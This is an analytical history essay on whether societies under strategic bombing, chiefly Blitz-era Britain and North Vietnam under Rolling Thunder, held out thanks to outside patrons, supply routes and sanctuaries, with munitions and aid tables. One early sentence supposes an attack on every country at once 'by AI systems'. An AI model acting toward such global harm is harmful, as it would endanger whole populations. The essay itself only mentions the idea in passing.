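# Outside patrons and sanctuary behind societies that withstood bombing

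## What does it mean to withstand bombing, and what counts as outside help?

Strategic bombing is air attack that aims to change an enemy's policy, or to win a war outright, without waiting for armies to win on the ground. The idea took shape after the First World War. Giulio Douhet, an Italian officer and early theorist of strategic bombing, expected bombers to reach the cities and terrified civilians to make their governments sue for peace. In 1928 he predicted that 300 tons of bombs would achieve this in a month. In ACOUP's *Collections*, a series on his blog, the historian Bret Devereaux compares that forecast with what happened. German aircraft dropped about 40,000 tons on London during the Blitz of 1940 and 1941, and Britain fought on. Britain and the United States then dropped about 2.5 million tons in their campaign against Germany, and German civilians did not force their government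 to make peace either.

A common argument from this history is that bombed societies rarely submit, so people are hard to subdue by force from a distance. The usual examples are Britain, North Vietnam, Serbia and Ukraine. The American and Israeli air war on Iran renewed interest in the argument in 2026. The Stimson Center (2026), a Washington research institute, wrote that a century of strategic bombing had reliably produced "not rebellion but solidarity", and Dylan Murphy's *Bombs cannot break a nation* (2026) made the same argument about wars from Vietnam to Iran.

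Tim Luckhurst of Durham University set out a fuller version in 2022, when Russian strikes were cutting off water and electricity in Ukrainian cities. He starts with the 57 consecutive nights of raids on London and intelligence reports that panic was rare. He then turns to Germany, where by the highest estimates 600,000 civilians died under Allied bombs without demanding surrender. He gives North Vietnam a single sentence and concludes that Russia's raids will probably strengthen Ukrainian resolve. His explanation leaves out outside help, and he never mentions the Soviet Union or the United States as suppliers of a bombed society. Luckhurst also records that the weekly meat ration fell in January 1941 from two shillings and twopence to one shilling and twopence, and he treats the cut as a test of morale. Where the remaining meat came from is a separate question, and it matters for judging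 how much Britain relied on outside help.

Accounts of societies that withstood bombing often leave out outside help. Responsible Statecraft's *History tells us coercion through airpower alone won't work* attributes North Vietnam's endurance to dispersed infrastructure, hardened defences and political resolve, and does not mention Soviet or Chinese supply. Devereaux notes that the factories that armed North Vietnam's forces were in China and above all in the Soviet Union, where American bombers did not go. A writer for the defence website 19FortyFive argues that Ukraine's economic centre of gravity is outside its territory and so beyond Russian attack. That is probably too strong, since Ukraine's people and farms are still in Ukraine, but it points to the objection that a country's endurance may depend on resources outside its borders.

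The objection is that each of these societies was part of a larger world that nobody was bombing, so the fact that they held out doesn't show that a society would hold out by itself. This doesn't diminish the courage of Londoners or the people of Hanoi. The objection matters most when someone extends the argument to an attack on every country at once, for instance by AI systems.

### Will and capacity

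A society withstands bombing if it keeps refusing the attacker's demands while the bombing continues, even if its economy or army breaks down. This refusal to submit is its will, as distinct from its capacity to feed people, run the economy and fight. Either can fail without the other. Writing from the attacker's side, the strategist M.L.R. Smith (2026) observes in *Regime Change from the Sky* that destroying facilities and killing commanders may weaken a state's ability to act without changing its will.

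Ukraine shows that the will to withstand bombing and the capacity to do so can diverge widely. Réseau Bastille's *L'intensification des bombardements menés par Poutine ne brisera pas la détermination* (2026) cites a December 2025 poll in which three quarters of Ukrainians rejected a deal that would have given up the unoccupied part of Donetsk, Russian-held Crimea and the hope of joining NATO. It also reports that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 70% in March 2026 to 20% in July because it was short of interceptors. The poll is evidence about will, and the interception rate is evidence about capacity. The article predicts, from history, that bombing will strengthen Ukrainian morale. That may be right, but stronger morale would not relieve the shortage of interceptors.

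A bombed society can also lose in two ways. It can submit, which means deciding to accept the attacker's terms, or it can be incapacitated, which means losing the ability to resist, whatever it decides. Military coercion seeks submission; the Hoover Institution's *Does Coercive Bombing Work?* defines it as action short of full-scale war to make an adversary change its behaviour. Germany did surrender in May 1945, but only after Berlin had fallen, when it had little ability left to resist. Air University's *Bombing to Win*, a critique of the political scientist Robert Pape, stresses that surrender in both theatres of the Second World War came only after decisive victories. Germany therefore counts as a society that did not submit to bombing, but it is poor evidence that a bombed society can go on functioning.

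Morale is a third, separate matter. Devereaux repeats the claim that bombing hardened civilian will in both Germany and Britain. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the official American study made after the war, gives a different picture of Germany in the passages quoted in Nelson Voice's *The Russian blitz may lead to an earlier Ukrainian victory*. It listed defeatism, fear, hopelessness, fatalism and apathy as the main psychological effects on Germans, and found that their anger tended to fall on the Nazi regime. The Survey's own words deserve more weight than a summary of them. If they are right, a society can withstand bombing while its people are miserable, and the popular claim that bombs strengthen resolve is doubtful as a general rule and stronger than the common argument needs.

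### Kinds of help, kinds of sanctuary

A patron is a state outside the attacked society that sends it arms, goods, money, repair crews or diplomatic backing. The forms of help need separate treatment because they make up for different losses. Weapons reduce the damage from bombing, or let the army hold its ground while cities are bombed. Civil goods such as food, fuel and spare transformers replace what the bombs destroyed or what the defender no longer has enough workers to make. Money pays soldiers and pensioners when the tax base has shrunk, and it buys imports if someone has the goods to sell and a route to deliver them. Foreign repair crews free the defender's own people for other work. Safe territory shelters factories, training camps and refugees.

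The hope of rescue can strengthen a society's will to resist before any supplies arrive. Kiran Pfitzner's *Are You Tired of Winning Yet?* (2026) takes this reasoning from the Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz. To make an opponent give in, an attacker has to put him in a position worse than the sacrifice demanded, and the position must not look temporary, "otherwise our opponent would wait for a better time and not give in". A patron, or even the prospect of one, gives the opponent reason to think a better time is coming. Losing that prospect should weaken the will to resist, and Devereaux counts a lack of international support among the reasons the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević gave way in 1999.

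A sanctuary is an area that supports the attacked society and that the attacker cannot reach or chooses not to strike. Some sanctuaries are out of range, as Detroit was for German bombers in 1940. Others are within range but spared. In the Korean and Vietnam wars, American aircraft could have hit Chinese and Soviet territory, but the United States held back, according to Devereaux, because it feared a wider and possibly nuclear war. A defender may also have sanctuary inside its own borders, in places too remote, well buried or scattered to bomb effectively. *Responsible Statecraft* credits Iran with this kind of sanctuary because of its size, strategic depth and hardened facilities.

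These protections end in different ways. Distance stops protecting a society when the attacker gets a longer-ranged aircraft or a closer base. Smith gives the example of Saipan and Tinian, Pacific islands whose capture brought the Japanese mainland within range of American B-29 bombers. Internal sanctuary lasts until the attacker finds the hidden sites or an army occupies the ground they stand on. Restraint can be partial, and a single order can end it. Ian Bremmer's *Europe Braces for a Russian Winter* (2026) describes Vladimir Putin as determined to escalate against both Ukraine and the Europeans who have kept it in the fight. Timothy Garton Ash's *The more Putin escalates his attacks on Europe* (2026) argues that Russia's shadow war, its hostile acts in Europe short of open war, is mainly meant to break European support for Kyiv. If so, Putin believes that this support matters, which is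 some evidence that it does, though attackers have held many false beliefs about bombing.

### The societies missing from the list

A study of only the societies that held out under bombing will miss whatever they shared with the societies that gave way. This selection problem is common in the popular literature. In the subtitle of *Christmas Bombings*, Jeff Stein (2022) makes the common argument that London, Tokyo and Hanoi did not surrender under air assault and that Ukraine would not either. But Japan surrendered in August 1945. Smith attributes the surrender to the combined pressure of ruined cities, severed sea supply, the Allied advance across the Pacific and the Soviet entry into the war, so bombing alone was not enough, but Tokyo still does not belong on Stein's list. In *Terror from the skies*, the military historian Jose Antonio Custodio (2026) names Warsaw and Rotterdam among the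 cities that Germany bombed before it turned on Britain. He takes his lesson about endurance from the British, although the other two cities fell, to armies as much as to aircraft.

A fuller count is less encouraging for the defender. *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Reiter (2001), collected all instances of coercion by air power from 1917 to 1999. Of the 53 cases, 19 (36%) succeeded and 34 failed, according to the tally reproduced in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Horowitz and Reiter defined coercion as a threat to inflict pain unless the target accedes to a demand, so some of the successes may have involved demands far smaller than national surrender. Their statistical analysis found that success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, and Pape told CBS News, in *Airstrikes alone unlikely to result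 in regime change in Iran, expert warns*, that air power alone had never toppled a regime. The common argument is therefore well supported for the largest demands, but "rarely" is too strong for limited ones, since coercion succeeded in about a third of all cases.

Horowitz and Reiter tested three hypotheses, none of which concerned outside support. Their tally shows that many targets refused to give in, but not how many of those had an outside patron.

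### Four tests of whether help mattered

If a patron sent help and the society held out, that does not show that the help was the reason. Four kinds of evidence would strengthen the claim that it was.

- **Size.** The help has to be large against the damage, or against what the defender could make for itself, in a unit that fits the loss: tons of food, megawatts of power, miles of track. Totals in money can mislead. A small shipment of something the defender cannot make at all may count for more than a large one of something it can.
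- **Timing.** Help that arrived after the crisis cannot have carried anyone through it, except as hope. Custodio writes that German attacks failed to break British morale or war production, "especially when American presence became felt by 1942". The Blitz had ended in May 1941, so that presence cannot explain how Londoners got through it. Earlier supplies might.
- **Interruption.** If a patron slowed its deliveries, or the attacker cut the routes, the defender's capacity should have dropped soon afterwards. Attack on supply routes is called interdiction. The fall in Ukraine's interception rate is the kind of evidence to look for, provided that no change in Russian weapons or tactics explains it.
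- **Absence.** Societies with little help should have done worse under comparable attack. Germany is an awkward case for the objection here. It had no great industrial patron standing outside the war, and Devereaux notes that its production tripled under bombing, until the loss of territory to the Allied armies cut it back.

Outside help may pass the test for capacity but fail the test for will. Comparing aided and unaided societies can also mislead, because patrons choose whom to back and have more reason to back a government that looks likely to hold out than one about to fall. Endurance attracts help as well as resulting from it, so a simple correlation would overstate the effect of help. In the Hoover Institution's *Does Attacking Civilian Infrastructure Weaken Or Strengthen A Hostile Regime And Population?*, Ralph Peters warns that generalisations from such cases are at least as likely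 to mislead as to enlighten, which is a fair warning with so few wars to compare.

### Other reasons a society might hold out

Four rival explanations need checking in every case, because each could account for endurance without a patron. The first is that the bombing may have been too light. Luckhurst gives 43,000 civilian dead for the Blitz, about one Briton in a thousand, and the Strategic Bombing Survey put German deaths from a far heavier campaign at 0.5 per cent of the population. These losses were terrible, but they left almost everyone alive to go to work. Surviving them is little evidence of how a society would respond to bombing ten times heavier.

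A farming economy gives bombers less to hit. Devereaux points out that most North Vietnamese did not depend on central utilities such as electricity, so wrecking a power station did not stop daily life as it would in a modern city. Horowitz and Reiter found that greater civilian vulnerability did not raise the chance of successful coercion, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But their finding is about whether governments submit, and a city without power could lose its capacity to function long before its government gives in.

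Repression could explain the endurance that commentators credit to solidarity. *The Air Power Illusion*, published in Pape's newsletter Escalation Trap, argues that sustained bombing gives a security apparatus more authority and makes dissent more dangerous. Even Britain banned the communist *Daily Worker* in January 1941, when the paper was campaigning for a negotiated peace. If repression were the main cause of endurance, dictatorships should have been harder to coerce than democracies, but Horowitz and Reiter found that regime type made no difference. Repression may still explain particular cases, especially Germany.

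Civil defence is the hardest of the four to separate from outside help. A defender can save lives and output by its own efforts through shelters, evacuation and the dispersal of factories, and Custodio wants the Philippine government to start planning for them now. But evacuees need food and somewhere safe to go. Where the food or building materials came from abroad, a patron provided part of what looks like civil defence.

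## How much did Britain depend on overseas supply during and after the Blitz?

The Blitz was Germany's mainly night-time bombing of London and other British cities from September 1940 to May 1941. British factories made nearly all the weapons Britain used during it, but much of the country's food and oil came by sea. American weapons arrived in bulk only from 1942, when few bombs were falling on Britain. They did less to help the cities survive than to let Britain fight a larger war abroad.

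### How heavy the bombing was

Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, report that bombing killed 41,000 people in the year to July 1941, seriously injured about as many and left a million homeless. Production suffered much less. Electricity use, a rough measure of a city's economic activity, fell by 10 to 25 per cent straight after a raid and nearly always returned to normal within ten days. Coventry, bombed in November 1940 (Harrison and Voth misprint the year as 1941), took six weeks. The effort of protection was a larger burden. By 1941 air-raid precautions and emergency services occupied 700,000 people full time and another 1.5 million part time. Even so, arms output rose steeply. Hall (1955), in *North American Supply*, a volume of the British official history, reports that the Ministry of Supply's index of military stores rose from 100 in the last four months of 1939 to 226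 in 1940 and 406 in 1941.

Britain may have coped because the bombing was light. Harrison and Voth count 74,000 tons of German bombs and missiles on Britain during the war, nearly 59,000 of them in 1940 and 1941. Allied long-range bombers dropped about two million tons on occupied Europe, or 27 times as much. Harrison and Voth present a ratio of more than 25 as a comparison of Germany with Britain, but their figures cover all of occupied Europe, so the ratio for Germany alone was lower.

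German war industry showed no shortfall when the Allies were dropping about 7,000 tons of bombs a quarter on economic targets, and only a partial one at 81,000. Germany dropped about 37,000 tons on Britain in 1940, nearly all in the second half of the year, or roughly 18,000 tons a quarter. Britain had the smaller economy, so a given tonnage should have hurt it more. Still, light bombing could by itself explain why British factories kept working, though it does not explain how Britain fed the workers.

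The raids then eased because Hitler turned against the Soviet Union. Germany dropped about 22,000 tons of bombs on Britain in 1941 and 3,300 in 1942. *The New Proportions of the War*, a chapter of Keith Hancock and Margaret Gowing's official history of the British war economy, credits Soviet resistance with "an immense easement" of Britain's strategic burden. Supplying the Soviet Union, however, added to Britain's economic burden. By the end of September 1941 Britain had sent it 450 aircraft, 22,000 tons of rubber and three million pairs of boots. Soviet resistance may have done more for British cities in 1942 than any cargo, though it would not appear in an account of supplies to Britain.

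### Where the weapons came from

R.G.D. Allen, the statistician of the British Supply Council in Washington, worked out where the British Empire's forces got their munitions. His table separates American weapons that Britain bought from those sent under Lend-Lease, the American programme that supplied allies with war goods from March 1941, generally without cash payment. The percentages below follow Hall. *The New Proportions of the War* prints 27.5 for Lend-Lease in 1944, which would bring that year's total above 100.

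| Source of munitions (% of supply) | Sept 1939–Dec 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Jan–June 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 90.7 | 81.8 | 72.6 | 62.4 | 61.2 | 66.1 |
| Canada | 2.6 | 5.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Rest of the Empire (chiefly India, Australia and New Zealand) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Purchases in the United States | 5.6 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
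| Lend-Lease | none | 2.4 | 12.2 | 24.5 | 27.2 | 21.0 |
| American total | 5.6 | 11.5 | 16.9 | 26.9 | 28.7 | 22.2 |

The American share was 5.6 per cent in the period that included the Battle of Britain and the first months of the Blitz, 11.5 per cent in 1941 and about 29 per cent in 1944. Even the 1941 figure overstates the help available during the raids, because much of that year's supply came after they had ended. Hall describes North American arms deliveries before the last months of 1941 as hardly "more than a trickle". Lend-Lease weapons arrived too late to explain how Britain withstood the Blitz.

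Some early shipments may have mattered more than their size suggests. The British army left most of its heavy equipment in France in 1940, including nearly 700 tanks. Between June and September the United States sent surplus army weapons, and it also handed over fifty old destroyers. These were useful mainly against invasion. Britain relied on its own fighters against bombers, and Roof (2014) judges in *The Empire at Sunset* that by 1941 it had more of them than it needed at home. Britain built 3,856 fighters between June and November of that year and kept two thirds of them in the country, while Singapore and the army in North Africa were short of fighters.

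From 1942 Britain did depend on overseas supply, at times awkwardly. British and American planners agreed that autumn that the United States would supply nearly all of Britain's transport aircraft, self-propelled guns and heaviest lorries. They expected American Sherman tanks to make up two thirds of Britain's new medium tanks in 1944. Only 60 per cent of the promised Shermans arrived, and some British armoured units that had converted to American tanks had to change back. They could do so because Britain had kept its own tank factories going, despite an American suggestion to cut them back. This is one of the few clear cases in which a shortfall in a patron's deliveries visibly affected the recipient, but it involved an army on the offensive, long after the Blitz.

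### Food, oil and people

Weapons are a poor measure of Britain's overall dependence. Hall, writing about munitions, warned that no general percentage could show the importance of the machine tools that Britain bought from the United States in 1939 and 1940. British factories needed them to make weapons, and no other country could supply them. Allen's table also leaves out food, fuel and raw materials. In 1941, food made up 29 per cent of the value of Lend-Lease to the Commonwealth, excluding oil, and munitions made up 32 per cent.

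Imports freed people for war work. *Cash and Carry*, an earlier chapter of Hancock and Gowing's history, reports that Britain employed fewer than a million people on the land, just under 5 per cent of its workforce, while Germany employed 11 million, or 27 per cent. At the German proportion, Britain would have needed about 5.4 million farm workers. This estimate is crude because the two countries farmed differently, but the gap of more than four million is over half the number of British civilians in war work in 1944. Importing oil gave a similar saving. Britain sent tankers to Persia, Iraq and America, while twelve German synthetic oil plants, with a combined capacity of 3.3 million tons a year, needed an estimated 2.4 million tons of structural steel.

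Before the war Britain imported two thirds of the calories it ate, according to Weir's *German Submarine Blockade, Overseas Imports, and British Military Production*. By 1942 food imports had fallen to about 2.7 million tons a quarter, half the rate of the war's first months. Yet average consumption fell only from about 3,000 calories a day before the war to between 2,800 and 2,900. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow crops, which feed more people per acre than livestock. The wheat harvest doubled between 1939 and 1943, the potato harvest nearly doubled, and the number of pigs fell by more than half. Harrison and Voth describe the resulting diet as adequate and monotonous. Food stocks dipped at the end of 1939 but then stayed above their pre-war level.

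The fall in food imports shows how far Britain could adapt, but not that it could have fed itself, since some ten million tons of food still arrived each year. Ministers chose those cargoes for the calories they packed into a ship. In a secret paper of 25 May 1940, which Cox introduces in *British Strategy in a Certain Eventuality*, the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, estimated that about 60 per cent of current imports would feed the population and keep essential arms factories running at a reduced rate. By 1942 imports other than oil had dropped to 55 per cent of the 1940 figure, and arms output was still rising. The Chiefs had been somewhat too cautious, though nobody found out how much lower imports could have gone.

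Weir uses the same resilience to argue that lost imports cut British military output by only a small amount. Planners found substitutes. Timber imports fell from 9.5 million tons a year to 1.75 million in 1943, while home production rose from 0.5 million to 3.75 million. For metals, Britain imported finished material instead of ore. Imports of finished aluminium more than doubled between 1939 and 1942, and Britain changed from a net exporter of finished steel into a net importer. This is good evidence that Britain could manage with fewer tons of imports, but weaker evidence of independence, because foreign smelters and steel mills had already processed the metal it imported.

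### Running out of dollars

Britain also had to pay for overseas supplies. The Neutrality Act of November 1939 let countries at war buy American arms only if they paid cash and carried them in non-American ships. The Johnson Act of 1934 already barred loans to governments that had defaulted on their debts to the United States, as Britain had. Money therefore limited American help well before American factories could produce much. In 1939 the British government tried to save its dollars for machine tools and materials, and to buy food where sellers would accept sterling.

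After the fall of France, Britain spent far more freely, and by the winter of 1940–41 it had nearly run out of gold and dollars. Roof describes how Britain borrowed gold from South Africa and sold investments at poor prices. American Viscose, a British-owned company in the United States, was sold so cheaply that its former owners sued the British government and won double what they had received. According to Hall, British and French contracts accounted for about 40 per cent of American aircraft production up to the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, so Britain helped to pay for the arms industry that later supplied it.

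Other countries gave Britain credit during the bombing. Most of the Empire, along with a few foreign countries such as Egypt, belonged to the sterling area, whose members pooled their dollar earnings in London and let Britain run up debts in sterling. By the end of the war Britain owed them £2,723 million. Canada was outside the area but also accepted sterling, and had accumulated more than £200 million by the time Lend-Lease began. From late 1940 it also spent its own shrinking stock of American dollars on goods for Britain. In April 1942 it turned the sterling debt into an interest-free loan of 700 million Canadian dollars and gave Britain another 1,000 million. Its parliament voted 1,000 million more for allied countries in 1943, most of it for Britain, and another 800 million in 1944.

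Lend-Lease removed the dollar problem on a much larger scale. The United Kingdom received about $27 billion of the $43.6 billion that the United States provided to all countries, and Allen estimates that it gave back goods and services worth about $5.7 billion. Because Britain no longer had to export to pay for most of its essential imports, it could cut production for export by around 70 per cent and move the workers into war industry. By June 1944, 55 per cent of the British labour force was in the armed forces or civilian war work, compared with 40 per cent in the United States. *The New Proportions of the War* calls a mobilisation on this scale physically impossible without American aid.

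That verdict applies to the war Britain fought in 1944. Roof is more optimistic about survival. He thinks that an Empire cut off from American supply could have armed the British Isles and probably one other theatre, but could not have won. If he is right, Britain could probably have held out for some time without American supply after 1941, but needed it to defeat Germany. However, his estimate covers only armaments and assumes that ships would keep arriving from the rest of the Empire.

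### The Atlantic route

Britain had little sanctuary at home. The Chiefs of Staff warned in May 1940 that German long-range bombers could reach the whole of the British Isles from their new bases. Single-engined fighters could escort them only over the south-east, which made daylight raids elsewhere dangerous, but at night no region was safe. Harrison and Voth add that the growing range of aircraft kept shrinking the areas to which Britain might have moved its factories. German bombers could not reach American and Canadian factories and farms, or the Canadian airfields of the British Commonwealth Air Training Plan, where aircrew could learn to fly without meeting German fighters. The plan was only starting in 1940, and it contributed far more to the later bomber offensive than to the defence of London.

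Germany could reach the ships that linked Britain to its overseas suppliers, and attacking them was its best chance of cutting off supply. The fall of France gave German submarines bases on the Atlantic. Britain, France, Norway and the United States began the war with just over 30 million tons of merchant shipping, and by the end enemy action had sunk 21.5 million tons of Allied and neutral ships. More than 30,000 merchant seamen died. The main defence was the convoy, a group of merchant ships sailing under naval escort. Large convoys were efficient because the number of escorts needed grows with the length of the perimeter, while the number of ships inside grows with the area. American shipyards mattered as much in the end, because from 1943 they were building ships faster than the enemy could sink them.

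Bombing and blockade also combined to reduce how much each ship carried in a year. Once the east-coast ports became too dangerous for normal use, ships waited idle at crowded western docks and their cargoes clogged the railways. The historian Reynolds, in *Churchill's impact*, says that throughout the war Churchill feared the cutting of the sea lanes more than anything else, including invasion. Weir disputes the common claim that the submarines nearly won, and the evidence of British output supports him, but he measured the loss of about 40 per cent of imports. *Cash and Carry* concludes that if Britain had lost the use of the sea altogether, it could neither have made effective war nor maintained its civilian population. Both conclusions can be true, because a country gives up imports such as bananas, toys and newsprint before it gives up wheat.

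### Was Britain alone?

On 18 June 1940 the *Evening Standard* printed a David Low cartoon in which a British soldier on a rock in a storm shakes his fist at approaching aircraft and says "Very well, alone". The historian David Edgerton calls it "one of the most misleading images in British history", according to The National's review of his book *Britain's War Machine*. A 2018 review in the New Statesman summarises his argument that the Empire and the European governments in exile supported Britain, and that Britain fought a global, capital-intensive war with the latest machinery. Prospect's *The Brexiteer notion that we stood alone in the war* also argues that the British Empire fought the war, and notes that Churchill's language was almost always imperial.

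Edgerton (2021), in *The Nationalisation of British History*, adds that the idea of Britain standing alone was not at all common during the war. Those who did say "alone" meant the Empire, and people more often thought the Empire had allies. Contemporaries could also speak loosely, as when a Chiefs of Staff paper of May 1940 examined how Britain could fight on "single-handed" while assuming full American economic and financial support.

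Allen's figures show that Britain made nine tenths of the Empire's munitions in 1940, and the rest of the Empire made less than 4 per cent. The claim that Britain stood "alone" is therefore close to the truth for weapons, but it is badly wrong for food, oil, raw materials and credit. Hall notes that the munitions table understates the contribution of Canada, Australia and the other overseas suppliers because it leaves these out. Whether the Empire counts as outside help is partly a matter of definition. Canada and Australia had entered the war by their own decision and could have done less, so they were patrons in the full sense. The colonies took orders from London, which made them closer to distant parts of the attacked state. Most bombed societies have no such territories.

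### What the hope of American entry did

In late May 1940 British leaders had to decide whether to fight on if France fell. The Chiefs of Staff assumed in their advice that America would support Britain. Without that support, they did not believe Britain could go on with "any chance of success". Their first question was whether Britain could hold out until help from the Empire and America took effect.

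The War Cabinet discussed the Chiefs of Staff's paper while the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, was pressing for an approach to Hitler through Mussolini. The National Archives' *Vital words of hope, 26 May 1940* describes the three-day argument between Halifax and Churchill. In a second paper, the Chiefs conceded that Germany held "most of the cards" and wrote that the outcome depended on whether the morale of the forces and the public would outweigh Germany's advantages, which they believed it would. Their advice therefore relied on American help for Britain to win and on British morale to last that long.

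*To continue alone* (2010), a study of May to July 1940, describes ministers who hoped first to survive, through a prospect of endless supplies, and then to win through American entry into the war. David Reynolds's essay *Churchill and the British 'Decision' to fight on in 1940* (2009) is subtitled "right policy, wrong reasons". According to a review published by the International Churchill Society (2013), one of the wrong reasons was the presumption of strong American support and an early American entry. The United States entered the war in December 1941, a year and a half after the decision and seven months after the Blitz ended.

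The Chiefs were also too optimistic in expecting Germany to have difficulty replacing its military equipment by the middle of 1941, when, as Cox observes, it was launching an enormous attack on the Soviet Union. But they overestimated the German air force, crediting it with 5,500 front-line aircraft when it deployed about 2,800 in the Battle of Britain. The cabinet chose to fight on after hearing advice that contained both kinds of error.

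The expectation of a patron therefore probably strengthened the will to resist well before the patron delivered much, as Clausewitz's reasoning about waiting for a better time would predict. How much it added is hard to say, because the evidence concerns a handful of ministers reading secret papers and doesn't show what Londoners in the shelters expected of America. Churchill also influenced those ministers. *To continue alone* stresses that he simply assumed Britain would go on fighting, and that his colleagues found this assumption hard to resist for tactical and psychological reasons. He might have won their support even if the forecast had been less hopeful.

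## How did Soviet and Chinese aid offset the bombing of North Vietnam?

The United States bombed North Vietnam from March 1965 to November 1968 in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. It wanted to slow the flow of men and supplies to the war in South Vietnam and to punish the North for supporting it. The North kept fighting, with growing deliveries of weapons, fuel, food and machinery from the Soviet Union and China. This aid supplied almost all of its air defence equipment and was worth several times the damage that American analysts could measure. The aid did not keep the power stations and the two largest factories running, and most of them had stopped working by June 1967. It also only partly explains how farming and traffic continued.

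### Six dollars of aid for each dollar of damage

The fullest figures come from a secret CIA study, *An Assessment of the Rolling Thunder Program Through 31 May 1967* (1967), based mainly on aerial photographs, pilots' reports and shipping records.

| Million US dollars | 1965 | 1966 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic damage | 36.2 | 93.3 | 129.5 |
| Military damage | 32.5 | 19.1 | 51.6 |
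| Total damage | 68.7 | 112.4 | 181.1 |
| Economic aid | 150 | 275 | 425 |
| Military aid | 245 | 445 | 690 |
| Total aid | 395 | 720 | 1,115 |

Aid over the two years was therefore about six times the damage. An earlier paper, the CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Rolling Thunder Program in North Vietnam* (1966), put the ratio at about five. Military aid also rose when the bombing began. North Vietnam had received $140 million of it in the twelve years to 1964, and received $245 million in 1965 alone.

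The ratio makes the aid look more useful for recovery than it was, because 62 per cent of it was weapons, which could not replace power stations. Economic aid alone was a little over three times economic damage. The damage figure is also incomplete. The CIA counted the cost of restoring what the bombs had hit, along with losses of rice, fish and exports. It left out the cost of moving factories, the cost of civil defence and the output lost to power cuts, which it thought came to tens of millions of dollars. Even if those items had added $100 million over the two years, economic aid would still have been nearly twice the economic damage.

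The dollar totals leave out labour. The CIA estimated that the bombing forced North Vietnam to divert between 575,000 and 700,000 people to air defence, repair, transport and the dispersal of industry, about half of them full time. The country could spare that many people, since the full-time civilians on repair and transport equalled only about 4 per cent of the men aged 15 to 49, and women made up some 40 per cent of the repair crews. People who could plan the work or operate heavy machinery were scarcer, and the army in the South needed experienced organisers too.

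Prices are another weakness. The CIA valued weapons at what the Soviet Union charged poorer countries for similar equipment, but until shortly before the assessment it had priced destroyed aircraft at American production costs. The CIA's *The Effectiveness of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam* (1966) put five MiG-17 fighters lost in 1965 at $3.4 million, or $680,000 each. At Soviet trade prices, a fighter of that type cost about $130,000. By June 1967 the CIA was using Soviet prices for both the aircraft delivered and the aircraft destroyed, so the choice of prices matters little when comparing weapons delivered with weapons destroyed, though it matters more when the same total includes bridges and rice. The claim that aid exceeded damage is safe, but the figure of six to one is only approximate.

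### Guns, missiles and fighters

North Vietnam made almost none of its own military hardware, according to CIA briefing notes filed under the title *Civilian Casualties Resulting from Rolling Thunder Program in North Vietnam* (1967). The Soviet Union sent the more advanced equipment, including surface-to-air missiles and most of the aircraft, while China sent mainly small arms, ammunition and trucks.

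North Vietnam's anti-aircraft guns increased from about 1,200 in February 1965 to about 6,000 two years later. The Soviet Union delivered some 4,400 guns of 37 to 85 millimetres in 1965 and 1966, enough to account for most of the increase. Radar sets increased from 24 in 1962 to 434 in February 1967. North Vietnam had no surface-to-air missiles until mid-1965. By the spring of 1967 it had around 30 missile battalions, which moved among some 180 prepared sites so that American pilots could not be sure which were occupied.

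Ground fire brought down 493 of the 580 American and South Vietnamese aircraft that the CIA listed as lost over the North, while missiles brought down 64 and fighters 23. North Vietnam had fired more than 2,700 missiles by the end of May 1967, or over 40 for each aircraft they brought down. The Soviet Union had sent about 2,750 replacements by then, at $30,000 each. The missiles were more useful than these losses suggest, because they forced pilots to fly low, within range of the guns. The fighters sometimes made pilots drop their bombs early. At least 56 strike aircraft were sent to attack a transformer station near Hanoi over nine days in April and May 1967. Five were lost, one mission turned back, and several aircraft jettisoned their bombs.

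Soviet weapons did not stop the bombing. The number of attack sorties (single flights by one aircraft) rose from 25,940 in 1965 to 82,170 in 1966, while combat losses fell from 0.67 per cent of attack sorties to 0.35 per cent, and then to 0.30 per cent in early 1967. The loss rate was about ten times as high within ten miles of Hanoi and Haiphong, the main port. The defences therefore made the most important places more dangerous to attack, which may have spared some targets. But the protection was limited, because in the same months American aircraft put most of the country's generating capacity out of action.

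### Chinese troops and the railways

China also sent support troops to build, repair and defend transport facilities, and up to 48,000 of them were in North Vietnam in mid-1967. Up to 34,000 of these were engineers who worked on the two railway lines between Hanoi and the Chinese border. North Vietnam had about 72,000 of its own people repairing transport routes full time inside the country, so Chinese engineers may have made up nearly a third of the full-time repair force. China also supplied anti-aircraft units, two to four divisions according to the CIA briefing notes. The Soviet Union had only 1,000 to 1,500 military technicians in the country by 1967.

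This help freed Vietnamese workers, though most of the engineers were in the north, while the heaviest bombing fell on the roads further south. The railways they kept open carried 420,000 of the roughly 1.5 million tons of goods that North Vietnam imported in 1966. About 60,000 tons of this rail cargo came from the Soviet Union across China, and probably almost all of it was military equipment. Delivery of the Soviet weapons that defended Hanoi thus depended on China's permission, at a time when the two patrons were bitter rivals. The CIA thought in 1966 that this was one reason North Vietnam stayed neutral in their dispute.

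The patrons also replaced vehicles faster than American aircraft destroyed them. The CIA's *Evaluation of Alternative Programs for Bombing North Vietnam* (1967), requested by the American secretary of defence, estimated that North Vietnam had lost about 3,400 trucks to air attack in 16 months but imported at least 4,400, so its fleet grew by about 1,000, to between 12,000 and 13,000. Trucks are a clear case of aid replacing a specific loss, because North Vietnam did not have to build the replacements and could drive them away from the places the bombers watched.

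### Electricity, fuel and steel

Imported goods replaced bombed power stations much less well. By 12 June 1967 American strikes had disabled about 150,000 kilowatts of generating capacity, roughly 80 per cent of the national total. North Vietnam had bought small diesel generators from the Soviet Union before the bombing and bought many more after the first attacks on power stations in 1965. Hanoi reportedly had five underground diesel stations with about 5,000 kilowatts of combined capacity. Together with the working part of the city's damaged main plant, these could meet 25 to 30 per cent of its normal demand. Haiphong had lost its central supply and relied on whatever diesel sets it could find. Some towns had only 10 to 15 per cent of their normal power.

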